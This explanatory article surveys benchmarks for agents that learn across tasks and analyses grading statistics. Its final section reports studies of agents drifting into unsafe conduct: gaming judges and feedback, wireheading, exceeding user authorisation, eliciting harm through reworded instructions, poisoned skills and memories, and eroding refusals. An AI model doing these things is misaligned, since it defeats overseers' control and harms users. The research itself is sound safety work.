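| Hermes-Agent | Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 20.3 | 30.0 | 12.5 | $103 |
| Hermes-Agent | Hy3 | 20.3 | 27.3 | 10.0 | $16 |
| Hermes-Agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 | $97 |
| Hermes-Agent | Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7 | 26.7 | 2.5 | $135 |
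| Hermes-Agent | GLM 5.3 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 5.0 | $103 |
| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7 | 24.0 | 5.8 | $212 |
| OpenClaw | Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 14.5 | 21.2 | 6.7 | $41 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Max | 18.2 | 19.8 | 1.7 | $102 |
| OpenClaw | Hy3 | 9.8 | 14.0 | 5.8 | $12 |
| OpenClaw | GLM 5.3 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 2.5 | $81 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | $48 |

Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.17% of levels in the first run and 47.67% in the second, when it finished 28 of the 120 ladders. Sixteen of the 17 systems passed more levels in the second run, with a median improvement of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most and finished 23 ladders, up from eight. The experiments didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current systems may score higher.

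Agents that pass the same share of levels can differ in how far they get. In the second run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra passed the same number of levels, but Sol finished 21 ladders and Terra finished 15. Sol also cost about two and a half times as much.

Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Each passed more levels with Hermes-Agent in both runs, and the second-run averages were 28.2% with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent also used 1.9 times as many tokens, partly because it reached more levels.

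This difference was already large at the first level of each ladder, where the agent has no earlier assignment from the same job to learn from. In the first run, the six models passed an average of 57% of first levels with Hermes-Agent and 40% with OpenClaw. Lessons remembered from previous ladders might explain some of this gap, but Hermes-Agent may simply be a better harness for doing the work, apart from its memory.

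### What the second run adds

The agent keeps its experience in both runs, so the improvement between them does not measure gain, meaning the stateful score minus the stateless score. The second run adds feedback and another attempt, which an agent can use to correct its current work without retaining anything for later. Even without feedback, a second attempt would raise the scores. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of passing a level would have a 75% chance of passing it at least once in two independent attempts.

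Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of retained knowledge. They say doing so would take a matched comparison that resets the harness to its initial state before each task and keeps everything else the same. By "task" they mean a whole ladder, so the comparison would measure what an agent carries from one ladder to the next, but not how much the processor agent's learning at level 1 helped it at level 2.

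To measure that, researchers would have to wipe the agent's notes before every level but keep its files, much as Asawa and colleagues do in their stateless runs. The benchmark can already start an agent at any level of a ladder, using earlier files that people have prepared, which would help.

Chance also affects the comparison between runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenClaw passed the second level of 13 ladders in the first run but only eight in the second, despite having more attempts. Notes from the feedback may have misled it, but one run of each kind isn't enough to tell this from bad luck. The same uncertainty applies to an extra test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash passed slightly fewer levels than Gemini 3.7 Flash in both runs.

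### Why agents finish so few ladders

In the second run, the percentage of all ladders on which Claude Opus 5 passed each level fell from 85.8% at level 1 to 23.3% at level 5. The results look different if we count only the ladders that had reached each level, so the fall may not mean that the model did much worse at later assignments or forgot what it had learned.

| Level | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Passed, of those that reached it (%) | Passed, of all 120 (%) |
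|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69.1 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70.0 | 23.3 |

Performance drops at level 2 but does not decline steadily after that. Claude Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 levels it attempted, or 76%. Of the 314 levels recorded as failures, it did not attempt 222 because it had already failed an earlier level in the ladder.

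Most of the decline therefore comes from the rule that an agent must pass one level to reach the next. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing any level would finish 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the ladders and pass about 46% of all levels. These figures are close to Claude Opus 5's, although this hypothetical agent doesn't learn or forget and finds every level equally hard.

A rising pass rate also would not prove that an agent was learning. Across the 17 systems, the median pass rate among ladders that reached each level rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. But hard ladders tend to end early, so the results at later levels come mostly from easier ones. If half the ladders were easy, with a 90% chance of passing each level, and half were hard, with a 40% chance, the overall pass rate would rise from 65% at level 1 to 88% at level 5 without any learning.

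The rubrics also grow, from an average of about 19 items at the first level to about 37 at the fifth, which makes a perfect submission harder. Experience from earlier levels may make it easier. The published pass rates combine all these effects, and those for the last level are often based on few cases. In the second run, the median number of ladders that reached level 5 was only 14.

### How often the grader is wrong

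A level fails if any one item fails, so even a fairly accurate grader could give many levels the wrong verdict. To test the grader, Zhao and colleagues had people label 732 rubric items from 60 submissions. The grader's labels matched theirs on 96.86% of items.

If its errors are independent, it has about a 42% chance (0.9686²⁷) of judging all 27 items in an average level correctly. The chance is 55% for an average first level and 31% for an average fifth level.

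A verdict can be right even when the grader misjudges an item, so the share of wrong verdicts isn't necessarily 58%. If a submission has five faults and the grader misses one, the submission still fails, as it should. A bad submission passes only if the grader misses every fault. Good submissions are more vulnerable to grading errors, since wrongly rejecting a single item is enough to fail one.

The errors are probably not independent either. When Zhao and colleagues had the grader assess 556 items three times, it gave the same answer all three times on 553, so its mistakes are unlikely to be random. It may misread a certain kind of evidence and make the same mistake on several items in one submission, which would leave more of the other submissions free of errors.

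Claude Opus 5's results allow a rough check of the grader. In the first run, with one submission per level, it reached the last level of 30 ladders and passed it on 24. If the grader wrongly rejected about 3% of correct items at random, flawless work would have passed only about nine times out of 30. So the grader's errors may cluster, or it may mostly err by accepting faulty work, in which case the published scores are too high. The ladders Claude Opus 5 got through may also have had unusually short rubrics.

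The human check is also small, covering about 12 items per submission, less than half the benchmark's average. Zhao and colleagues don't report agreement on whole verdicts, which would be more useful because the scores depend on those verdicts.

### Two related benchmarks

An earlier benchmark, *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), did compare agents with and without experience. It gave them a fixed series of tasks that required database commands, Linux commands or searches of a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts. Before each task, agents with experience received some of their latest successful attempts as examples.

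Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, solved 19% of the database tasks without examples, 41% with one and 78% with 64. Qwen2.5-32B did worse with examples, solving 82% of the tasks without them and between 71% and 77% with them. On the Linux tasks, Llama's score rose from 43% to 50% with four examples but fell to 42% with 32. Zheng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material and long inputs limit how much the examples help.

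They also found a way to use many examples without putting them all in one input. The model answers several times, each time with a different group of examples, and the most common answer is used. In one database test with 16 examples, this raised Llama's success rate from 61% to 75%. These comparisons are better evidence of the effect of experience than the *Continual Learning Exam* results, but the models are old and the tasks are closer to exercises than to jobs. An AI model generated the database and Linux tasks as practice in particular commands.

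*ClawMark* (2026) is closer to office work. Its 100 tasks each last two to six simulated working days and use files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and spreadsheets. In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage over six days and must not approve or reject it before the fire department's final report arrives. Overnight, new emails come in and records change, sometimes without notice to the agent. Programs check the results without using a model as a judge.

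The best system completed 20.0% of the tasks in full. On the 73 tasks that last three days, six of the seven models did worse on the second day, after the first outside changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 83.1 to 72.6 points out of 100. The second day's work may also have been harder, but the models clearly had trouble noticing changes. They failed 56.5% of the checks on whether they had noticed an unannounced change, compared with 31.6% of all checks.

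An invoice agent needs this ability too, because it shouldn't rely on yesterday's notes if a supplier has changed its bank details. But *ClawMark* deletes the simulated office after each task and carries nothing over to the next. It tests whether an agent can keep track of one job over several days, not whether it improves from one job to the next.

### Work without a screen

In the *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent reads messages, changes records and submits files by calling functions, of which there are 1,024 across 19 applications. It never has to find a button or interpret a screenshot. The agents in *LifelongAgentBench* and *ClawMark* also use commands and tools.

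How much this leaves out depends on the job. The processor engineer would do much of the work with files, simulators and typed commands anyway, while an accounts clerk spends far more time in forms and menus. If the invoice agent could set a tax code by calling a function, it wouldn't need to learn that the July update had moved the field to a second tab, but it would still have to learn that the firm now requires a purchase order number and where to get one.

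The benchmark therefore covers preferences, professional rules and ways of organising work better than interface use. Clicking in the wrong place can't make an agent fail a level, so the low scores point to difficulties that agents working at a screen would probably share. A high score would be less informative about those agents, because an agent could learn all the rules in a ladder and still be unable to apply them in the real application.

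## Tests of learning across sessions and in changing software

The *Continual Learning Exam* tests agents without showing them a screen. An agent that has to click through accounting software is harder to test because its screenshots take up a lot of context, the layout can change, and its mistakes stay in the records.

### What a screen adds

Keeping the whole history worked well in Continual Learning Bench, where agents dealt with text, but screenshots would fill the context much sooner. If each invoice takes 15 screenshots of a thousand tokens each, the invoice agent would fill a million-token context after 66 invoices, about a third of a day's work.

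Guo and colleagues point out that an observation of an interface ties a button's appearance to its position on the screen. A note that gives the save button's position becomes wrong when the vendor moves the button or someone resizes the window. A click in the old place may then hit a different button.

Actions in the software have lasting effects too. If the agent saves an invoice twice, the duplicate remains the next morning and may make the month's total wrong. Many programs also suggest recent entries or reopen the last page, so researchers could wipe the agent's notes and still leave it clues from earlier work in the application.

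For a fair comparison, researchers therefore need to be able to restore the application, usually from a snapshot of a virtual machine that contains the software and its records. They can then decide separately whether the agent keeps its notes and whether the application keeps its records. If they restore the application before every task, any difference between an agent with notes and one without comes from the notes or from chance. Letting both the notes and the records carry over is closer to real work, but then a bad result could come from misleading notes or damaged records.

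### Phone tasks with three attempts

*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) resets the phone but lets the agent keep its memory. It has 128 tasks in 26 apps on emulated Android phones, and a good solution takes 36.2 steps on average. In one task, the agent gets details of flats from Apartments.com, finds company addresses with Bing, looks up commuting times in Citymapper and writes its analysis in Joplin, a note-taking app.

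The first attempt at each task tests memory within a session. In 115 of the tasks, the agent has to carry information from one step or app to another. Liu and colleagues measure how much of it the agent retains, so remembering two out of three headlines earns a better retention score than remembering none. The other 13 tasks provide a baseline. If an agent does well on those and badly on the 115, poor memory is a more likely explanation than inaccurate tapping, though 13 tasks is a small baseline.

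The benchmark tests learning across sessions by letting the agent retry tasks. When the agent fails or runs out of steps, the system restores the phone and lets the agent try again with whatever it has stored, up to three attempts in all. One measure gives more credit the sooner the agent recovers from a failure. The tasks also form 64 pairs with similar apps and requirements but different details, so researchers can check whether what the agent learned from one task helps with the other.

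Explicit long-term memory improved learning across sessions by 21.9 percentage points among the 11 agents tested. Computing demands and transfer between applications remained major obstacles. Liu and colleagues also conclude that short-term memory is indispensable, which is expected because the tasks were designed to require it.

Extra attempts raise scores even without learning, as in the second run of the *Continual Learning Exam*. So the 21.9 points are evidence of learning only to the extent that otherwise similar agents without long-term memory had the same number of attempts. The paired tasks are a stronger test because an agent can't solve the partner task by repeating its earlier clicks.

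Grading errors add more uncertainty. A model first looks at the list of actions and the last three screenshots, and passes the attempt only if success is beyond doubt. Otherwise, another model describes every step, and the grader can retrieve specific earlier screenshots. On 256 attempts at the benchmark's own tasks, 92.4% of the passes given by the most accurate combination of models were correct, and it found 93.8% of the real successes, at about 21 cents per attempt. For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues chose a combination that cost 7 cents per attempt. About one in six of its passes was wrong, and it missed one in five real successes. Wrong passes matter more when an agent has three attempts, because each failed attempt is another chance for the grader to pass it by mistake.

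### The same step many times over

An expense report with fifty receipts requires the agent to follow the same procedure fifty times. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, built 100 desktop tasks of this kind, including expense reports, insurance claims and marking a class's exams. They write the whole job as:

M = {m_pre, m₁, m₂, …, m_N, m_post}

In an expense report task, m_pre is entering the employee's name and number, each of the N middle parts is entering one receipt, and m_post is completing the summary and submitting the report. The task gets longer as N grows. Most tasks take 50 to 200 steps, while those in the original OSWorld typically take fewer than 30.

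The receipts are separate, but they all go into one report. A receipt entered in the wrong row can displace the next, and one wrong amount makes the total wrong. The benchmark has 12 working environments modelled on real workflows. They include photographed receipts and scanned documents, from which Wu and colleagues removed private information.

The table compares three agents with five people who had not helped prepare the tasks. Each cell has two scores out of 100, apparently for the easier and harder halves of the benchmark.

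| | Business | Academic credentials | Education | Note taking | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 / 82.8 | 87.6 / 75.8 | 84.4 / 76.8 | 94.1 / 88.3 | 86.5 / 74.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9 / 61.2 | 67.7 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 35.4 | 79.0 / 65.7 | 54.1 / 38.6 |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 47.9 / 30.6 | 40.8 / 37.1 | 2.7 / 0.0 | 40.5 / 34.7 | 35.6 / 14.8 |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.9 / 30.0 | 34.3 / 19.1 | 15.2 / 1.6 | 34.9 / 23.9 | 27.2 / 7.3 |

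GPT-5.4 comes closest to people on the easier business tasks but scores more than 30 points below them on insurance claims. The gap may be smaller for newer models.

Wu and colleagues tried having a planner give each item to a separate agent. This didn't solve the problem, because one agent's error in the shared report still affected later agents.

Wu and colleagues had more success with a demonstration, which they report improved the agents' performance. In their method, GraphDemo, a person shows the repeated step on a few items, and the system stores the procedure as a graph of causes and effects. A recording of the whole job would be too long for the model's context.

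UI-Mate's single demonstration showed the agent the same task it then had to do. With GraphDemo, the agent has to apply the procedure to receipts that were not in the demonstration, which is closer to learning a job. But a person still has to choose what to teach, and the test ends when the agent submits the report, so it doesn't show whether the agent would do better next month. Researchers could test that by giving the agent a second pile of receipts, once with its notes from the first pile and once without them.

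### When the harness grows

An agent's performance can also change because someone adds to its harness. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests three kinds of addition: tools, skills, and helper agents that can take over part of a job. It has 17 streams with 802 tasks, drawn from the benchmarks *Agents' Last Exam* and EnterpriseOps-Gym. Each stream starts with a core set of tools, skills or helpers and adds less common ones in stages, without removing earlier ones.

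In the deployment test, the agent's weights stay fixed and it keeps no experience between stages, so any drop in its scores on earlier tasks must come from the additions or from chance. Adding helper agents on tasks from *Agents' Last Exam* produced the worst backward transfer (the effect on earlier tasks), at −34.7%. Salesforce Research calls this "harness-induced forgetting", although the agent has lost no knowledge and removing the additions should restore its performance.

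One way additions can lower scores is by making the agent choose between functions with similar names. Suppose the invoice agent has one function for creating invoices, and the firm adds others for sales invoices, recurring invoices and drafts. If entering an invoice takes 12 function calls, and each now carries a 2% chance of a wrong choice that the agent can't undo, an agent that used to succeed every time will succeed about 78% of the time (0.98¹²).

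With more skills, the agent has to find and open the right one. Using helper agents is even harder, because the main agent has to decide what to hand over, explain it and combine the results. For example, it might pass an invoice to a helper without mentioning the purchase order rule. This may be why the largest fall came from adding helpers, though one extreme result doesn't show that helpers usually do the most harm.

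A separate test lets the agent keep what it learns from one stage to the next. On the tool streams from EnterpriseOps-Gym, one method, MemToolAgent, raised the score to 38.6%. On *Agents' Last Exam*, most methods scored close to or below an agent without experience. Methods that preserved performance on earlier tasks often made the agent worse at using new additions. For example, an invoice agent's notes might describe how to enter invoices one at a time. If the firm then installs a tool for importing them in batches, the notes would still work, but they could keep the agent from using the better method.

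### Sessions that nobody resets

Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes an experiment from *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues. Agents did one task after another, while the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions all carried over. The researchers built the task sequences from Gaia2, a benchmark of assistant tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Agents that scored well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as old context and errors accumulated. Voss gives no figures for the drop, so it is hard to judge how serious it was.

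The sequences may not involve a screen either. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Gaia2 as a simulated phone that agents operate through 101 program functions. The phone has email, chat, a calendar and contacts.

The drop doesn't contradict the gains in Continual Learning Bench, because Asawa and colleagues chose problems that agents could learn from. In an ordinary sequence, an agent may learn little from earlier tasks, and its mistakes can carry over into later ones. If it puts a meeting on the wrong day, the meeting will still be there later.

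*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) found a similar weakness in longer projects. Its 32 everyday projects are set in a simulated world with 70 web applications, and later stages of each project depend on earlier decisions and results. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a complete project than on the same kinds of subtask in isolation, even though the scoring criteria were identical. The best system completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no system completed a whole project.

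Starting over can therefore help, but it also discards useful work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested this on long data-analysis sessions by resetting the environment once partway through and comparing accuracy on the remaining requests with accuracy on the same requests without a reset. Resetting helped when the agent had been doing badly and hurt when it had been doing well.

Part of this pattern could be chance. The researchers grouped tasks by accuracy without a reset, so the low group would include some sessions that went badly by luck. Those would tend to improve in another run with or without a reset, and lucky sessions would tend to get worse. But the explanation about errors and useful work is still plausible. Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on, as they relied more on earlier results and checked less.

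The invoice agent's harness could start a new session every morning and keep only the notes. That would clear old screenshots and half-finished reasoning while preserving the purchase order rule. It wouldn't correct an invoice the agent entered wrongly the day before.

Froger and colleagues also tried to train agents for uninterrupted work. Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for each task separately. Their method, Seq-RL, trains the agent on sequences of tasks, so it can learn how its actions affect later tasks. If the invoice agent saves a new supplier under a misspelt name, it may still get the full reward for that invoice. When it trains on a sequence, it can lose reward later if it can't find the supplier for the next invoice.

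According to Voss, this training made agents more reliable and helped on kinds of task they had not trained on. Those gains would be valuable even if the weights stayed fixed after release. But an agent that has learned to leave its records in good order may still learn nothing new from the firm it works for.

### A benchmark that combines the pieces

None of these benchmarks combines work from real jobs, graphical software, a long stream of related tasks and a comparison with an agent whose memory has been wiped, but some have several of these features. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) sets 360 tasks across linked sessions with an assistant, and 303 of them require the agent to remember both facts about the user and how to do something. Many of the relevant sessions are months apart. *SCLATE* (2026) runs agents with different memory systems through 30 simulated workdays and includes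 runs without memory.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* compares how agents do on the same research tasks when their state is kept and when it is reset. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best after a reset, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly caught up with them when it kept its experience. The agents work through commands, so the test can't show whether they would learn as well from screenshots.

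A small combined benchmark could use the invoice agent. Accountants would write 60 invoice tasks based on their own work, including credit notes, dollar invoices and invoices split between departments. The agent would complete them in the graphical interface of a free accounting package. The fictional firm would have a few private rules, which the agent could learn from error messages or the accountant's corrections.

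After invoice 30, an update to the package would move the tax code to a second tab and rename "Open orders" to "Commitments." One subsidiary would keep the old version, so the agent would still need some of what it had learned about that version. The result on invoice 31 would be especially informative, because notes about the old menus could make the learning agent do worse than an agent with no notes.

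Each run would use the same model and start every invoice from the same prepared copy of the package. Five repeats would give these totals:

| Run | What the agent keeps | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Its notes from earlier invoices | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| Wiped | Nothing | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| Instructed | One page from the accountant, written before the update | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| Retest | The learning agent's notes, with no changes allowed | 20 × 3 × 5 = 300 |

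The gain from learning is the difference between the learning and wiped runs. Comparing the learning run with the instructed run shows whether learning is better than a fixed page of instructions, which is the cheaper choice for many firms. For the retest, the agent would do 20 separate invoices in the old version before the run, just before the update and at the end. A lower score at the end than just before the update would mean the agent had lost some of its ability to handle the subsidiary's invoices. Researchers would also shuffle the invoices within each half between repeats.

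The cost depends mainly on the length of the tasks. Suppose each invoice takes 30 screenshots of a thousand tokens, and the harness sends all earlier screenshots from that invoice with each new request. The model then reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 tokens per invoice. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that costs about $1.40, or roughly $1,700 for all 1,200 attempts. This leaves out the model's output, the virtual machines and the accountants' time. Running the memory system would probably add little. In *SCLATE*, the memory system's own calls used a median of 4.2% of tokens, not counting the stored notes that the agent reads.

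Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per task on *OSWorld 2.0*, so the same 1,200 attempts on tasks of that length would cost about $86,000. A first version should therefore use short tasks and spend its budget on repeating them.

Even so, it could miss a moderate amount of forgetting. If the agent succeeds about 60% of the time, the comparison between the learning and wiped runs has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The retests have a margin of about 14 points because they include only 100 attempts at each stage. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, but one bad note can affect many invoices in the same run, so the true margins would be wider. Doubling the retest invoices would narrow the retest margin to about 10 points and cost roughly $400 more.

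## How an agent can become less safe as it learns

An invoice agent could do well on such a benchmark and learn a habit that its firm would never allow. Suppose it finds that small invoices go through faster if it marks them as already approved. It still enters every figure correctly and takes fewer steps, so its score rises while the accountant loses control over what the firm pays.

This is behaviour drift, a change in how the agent acts that comes from what it has learned since the firm tested it. Much drift is harmless, and some of it is the improvement the firm wanted. To show that an agent has become less safe, someone has to compare it with its earlier self on the same kind of work. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, write the condition as:

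J(A_K; Q) < J(A₀; Q)

Q is a range of tasks, each with a safety rule, such as never paying an unapproved invoice. A₀ is the agent before learning, and A_K is the same agent after K updates. J is the average rate at which the agent follows the rules.

A fixed agent can also break rules, sometimes very consistently. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" to mean going beyond what the user authorised during a single task, rather than changing through learning. Among tasks where this happened at least once in four runs, it happened in about 83–86% of the runs. So if the firm finds its agent overstepping in September, it needs to compare the results with June's before attributing the problem to learning.

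*Agent Drift* (2026) argues that agents can drift even if their weights are fixed, because what they write to shared memory affects what they do next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that builds up over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing unusual at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour had changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough estimate. If each invoice counts as one interaction, the invoice agent would reach that point in a week.

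### What a fixed agent already gets wrong

In the Ohio State project *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for serious harm that computer-use agents cause without being asked to. In one example, a user wanted a remote-login account with limited privileges. When the request was reworded slightly, the agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack.

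The AutoElicit system starts from an ordinary OSWorld task. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. Other models filter out wordings that sound unrealistic or include a direct request for the harm. The agent then attempts the task. If it does no harm, AutoElicit uses the record of the attempt to reword the instruction again, for up to ten rounds.

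The table shows how often this search found a harmful result, as a percentage of the reworded instructions it started from. Operator is an OpenAI agent.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5 | 60.8 |
| Operator | 81.6 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 86.7 |

These rates show that a persistent search can usually find a harmless-sounding request that leads an agent to cause harm, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The automatic evaluator also raises false alarms, since people confirmed only 79.5% of the harms they checked. The evaluator rated about a tenth of Haiku's results as high or critical in severity.

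The same wordings often led other agents to cause harm. Jones and colleagues tried 117 verified wordings on seven more agents, three times each, and between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings led to harm at least once, depending on the agent. Many didn't state a limit. For example, agents deleted too much when asked vaguely to clean up.

The invoice agent might respond to "tidy up the supplier list" by deleting suppliers who still have unpaid invoices. If it is as likely to do this in September as in June, it has not drifted. Learning could make this mistake more or less likely.

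### Feedback that approves the wrong work

An agent learns to repeat what its feedback rewards. Even a fairly accurate judge such as CUAJudge passes some failed attempts. Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning, but a judge that always misses the same fault teaches the agent to commit it. For example, a judge that compares an invoice with the PDF but never checks who approved it will reward the agent even when it skips approval.

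In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and stored its experience. The researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

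They also wrote 40 cases in which a habit with good past ratings was wrong for the new request. In a medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Seven models followed the bad habit 71.8% of the time on average, but never did so without the stored experience. Telling the models to treat the experience as a reference and not a rule reduced this to 51.4%. The researchers chose the misleading experience themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often agents would learn a bad habit.

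In SEABench, agents form the lessons themselves. Each agent works as a personal assistant with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, bank records and other data about a fictional user. It does five tasks, and a model gives it feedback on how completely it did them. The agent can use this feedback to rewrite its instructions, its memory procedures or its skills. The researchers then stop the learning and give five more tasks to both the agent and a copy that never learned. They grade safety separately and never show the agent those grades.

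Learning raised the agents' completion rate on these later tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. Das and colleagues then searched for wordings that would make the learning agents break a safety rule but not the copies. In the 720 tests, the learning agents broke a rule in 43.9% and the copies in none. Across all the wordings tried in the search, the learning agents broke a rule in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the copies in 833 (24.3%). The true gap may be smaller still, because the search favoured wordings on which only the learning agent would break a rule.

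Some stored lessons were plainly unsafe. One agent made a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Agents that learned through tools and skills failed in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that learned through instructions and 37.1% for those that learned through memory.

These measurements come from simulations, but Cursor had a related problem in a real product when Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. An agent might even tamper with its feedback directly, which researchers call wireheading. A commenter raised this possibility on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the LessWrong series by Subramani and colleagues. The reply was that continual learning does make wireheading more likely, though a model could also wirehead during ordinary training, and a learning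 agent need not have access to its reward.

### False and hostile content that outlasts the session

The invoice agent reads many documents that its firm did not write. One might contain a false notice that a supplier has changed its bank details. An agent without notes could send one payment to the wrong account. An agent that saves the new details in its notes as a fact about the supplier may also send payments for later, genuine invoices to that account.

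Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied how harmful instructions can survive in an agent's skills. They tested 21 combinations of four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and several methods for learning skills. Every agent used the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent did nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones, updating its skills after every three tasks. The researchers then deleted everything except the skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks.

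Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. They later retrieved one in 19 of them, and the retrieved skill caused harm in the new session in 15. For example, a skill for setting up a software project might also send private settings to an outside address, even though the user didn't ask for that in the new session. Agents without learned skills caused almost no harm in the new session.

On average, the learning agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks, but in only 1.5% when all their earlier tasks had been harmless. So the harm came mainly from the hostile earlier tasks, not from learning in general. Even before learning, the model carried out 44% to 65% of the harmful tasks, depending on the agent, so a model that refused more of them would probably have saved fewer unsafe skills.

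*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that misleading memories and unreliable tool results could also cause unsafe behaviour. Biased user feedback strengthened the effect over time.

Agents are also bad at checking what they take in. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in 371 samples based on popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the samples. When told to assess the project's safety first, that model refused 69.0%.

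Correcting the stored material can help considerably, and in *MemEvoBench* it worked better than adding safety instructions to the prompt. Mao and colleagues built a checker that removes unsafe steps when an agent saves a skill and makes risky skills less likely to come up later. In tests with one agent, OpenClaw, the checker reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but task completion also fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to preserve useful steps kept completion at 52.0% and harm at 5.3%.

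### Practice at one job and lost refusals

An agent that processes invoices gets thousands of rewards for finishing tasks and almost none for declining them. If a manager asks it to backdate an invoice into last year's accounts, the agent might refuse in June but agree in September, even though none of its training involved backdating.

Shao and colleagues found this kind of change in SEAgent, the computer-use agent that trains itself on unfamiliar software. After training, it was less safe in most categories of RiOSWorld, a safety test for computer-use agents. It carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites. The researchers tried to repair a different self-trained model with extra safety training, but this raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

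An agent can also start refusing fewer harmful requests while its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a separate coding agent despite the similar name, stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before storing them and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Reminding the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

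Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience has this effect more generally in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. (A different group made the *Continual Learning Exam*.) Agents stored workflows from harmless web or household tasks and then received harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the agents gained this experience.

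| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
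| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 results got worse, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Longer inputs don't explain the change. In a related test, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51% with stored experience, but only to 38% with ordinary instructions of the same length. Retrieving more experiences at once also made agents less safe.

Part of the increase reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined requests that led to harm only after the agent gained experience, and found that memory had sometimes only helped the agent format its output correctly. This was the main cause in up to 17% of the web cases and between 18% and 39% of the household ones. In those cases, the agent may have been prone to harmful actions all along but unable to finish the task.

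Mao and colleagues' low rate of 1.5% after harmless work doesn't contradict these results, because their final tasks were also harmless. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary experience makes an agent more likely to carry out a harmful request, but seldom makes it cause serious harm when the request is harmless. SEABench's agents did break rules during harmless requests, which complicates this conclusion, but SEABench also counts subtler faults, such as including an unnecessary private detail in a message.

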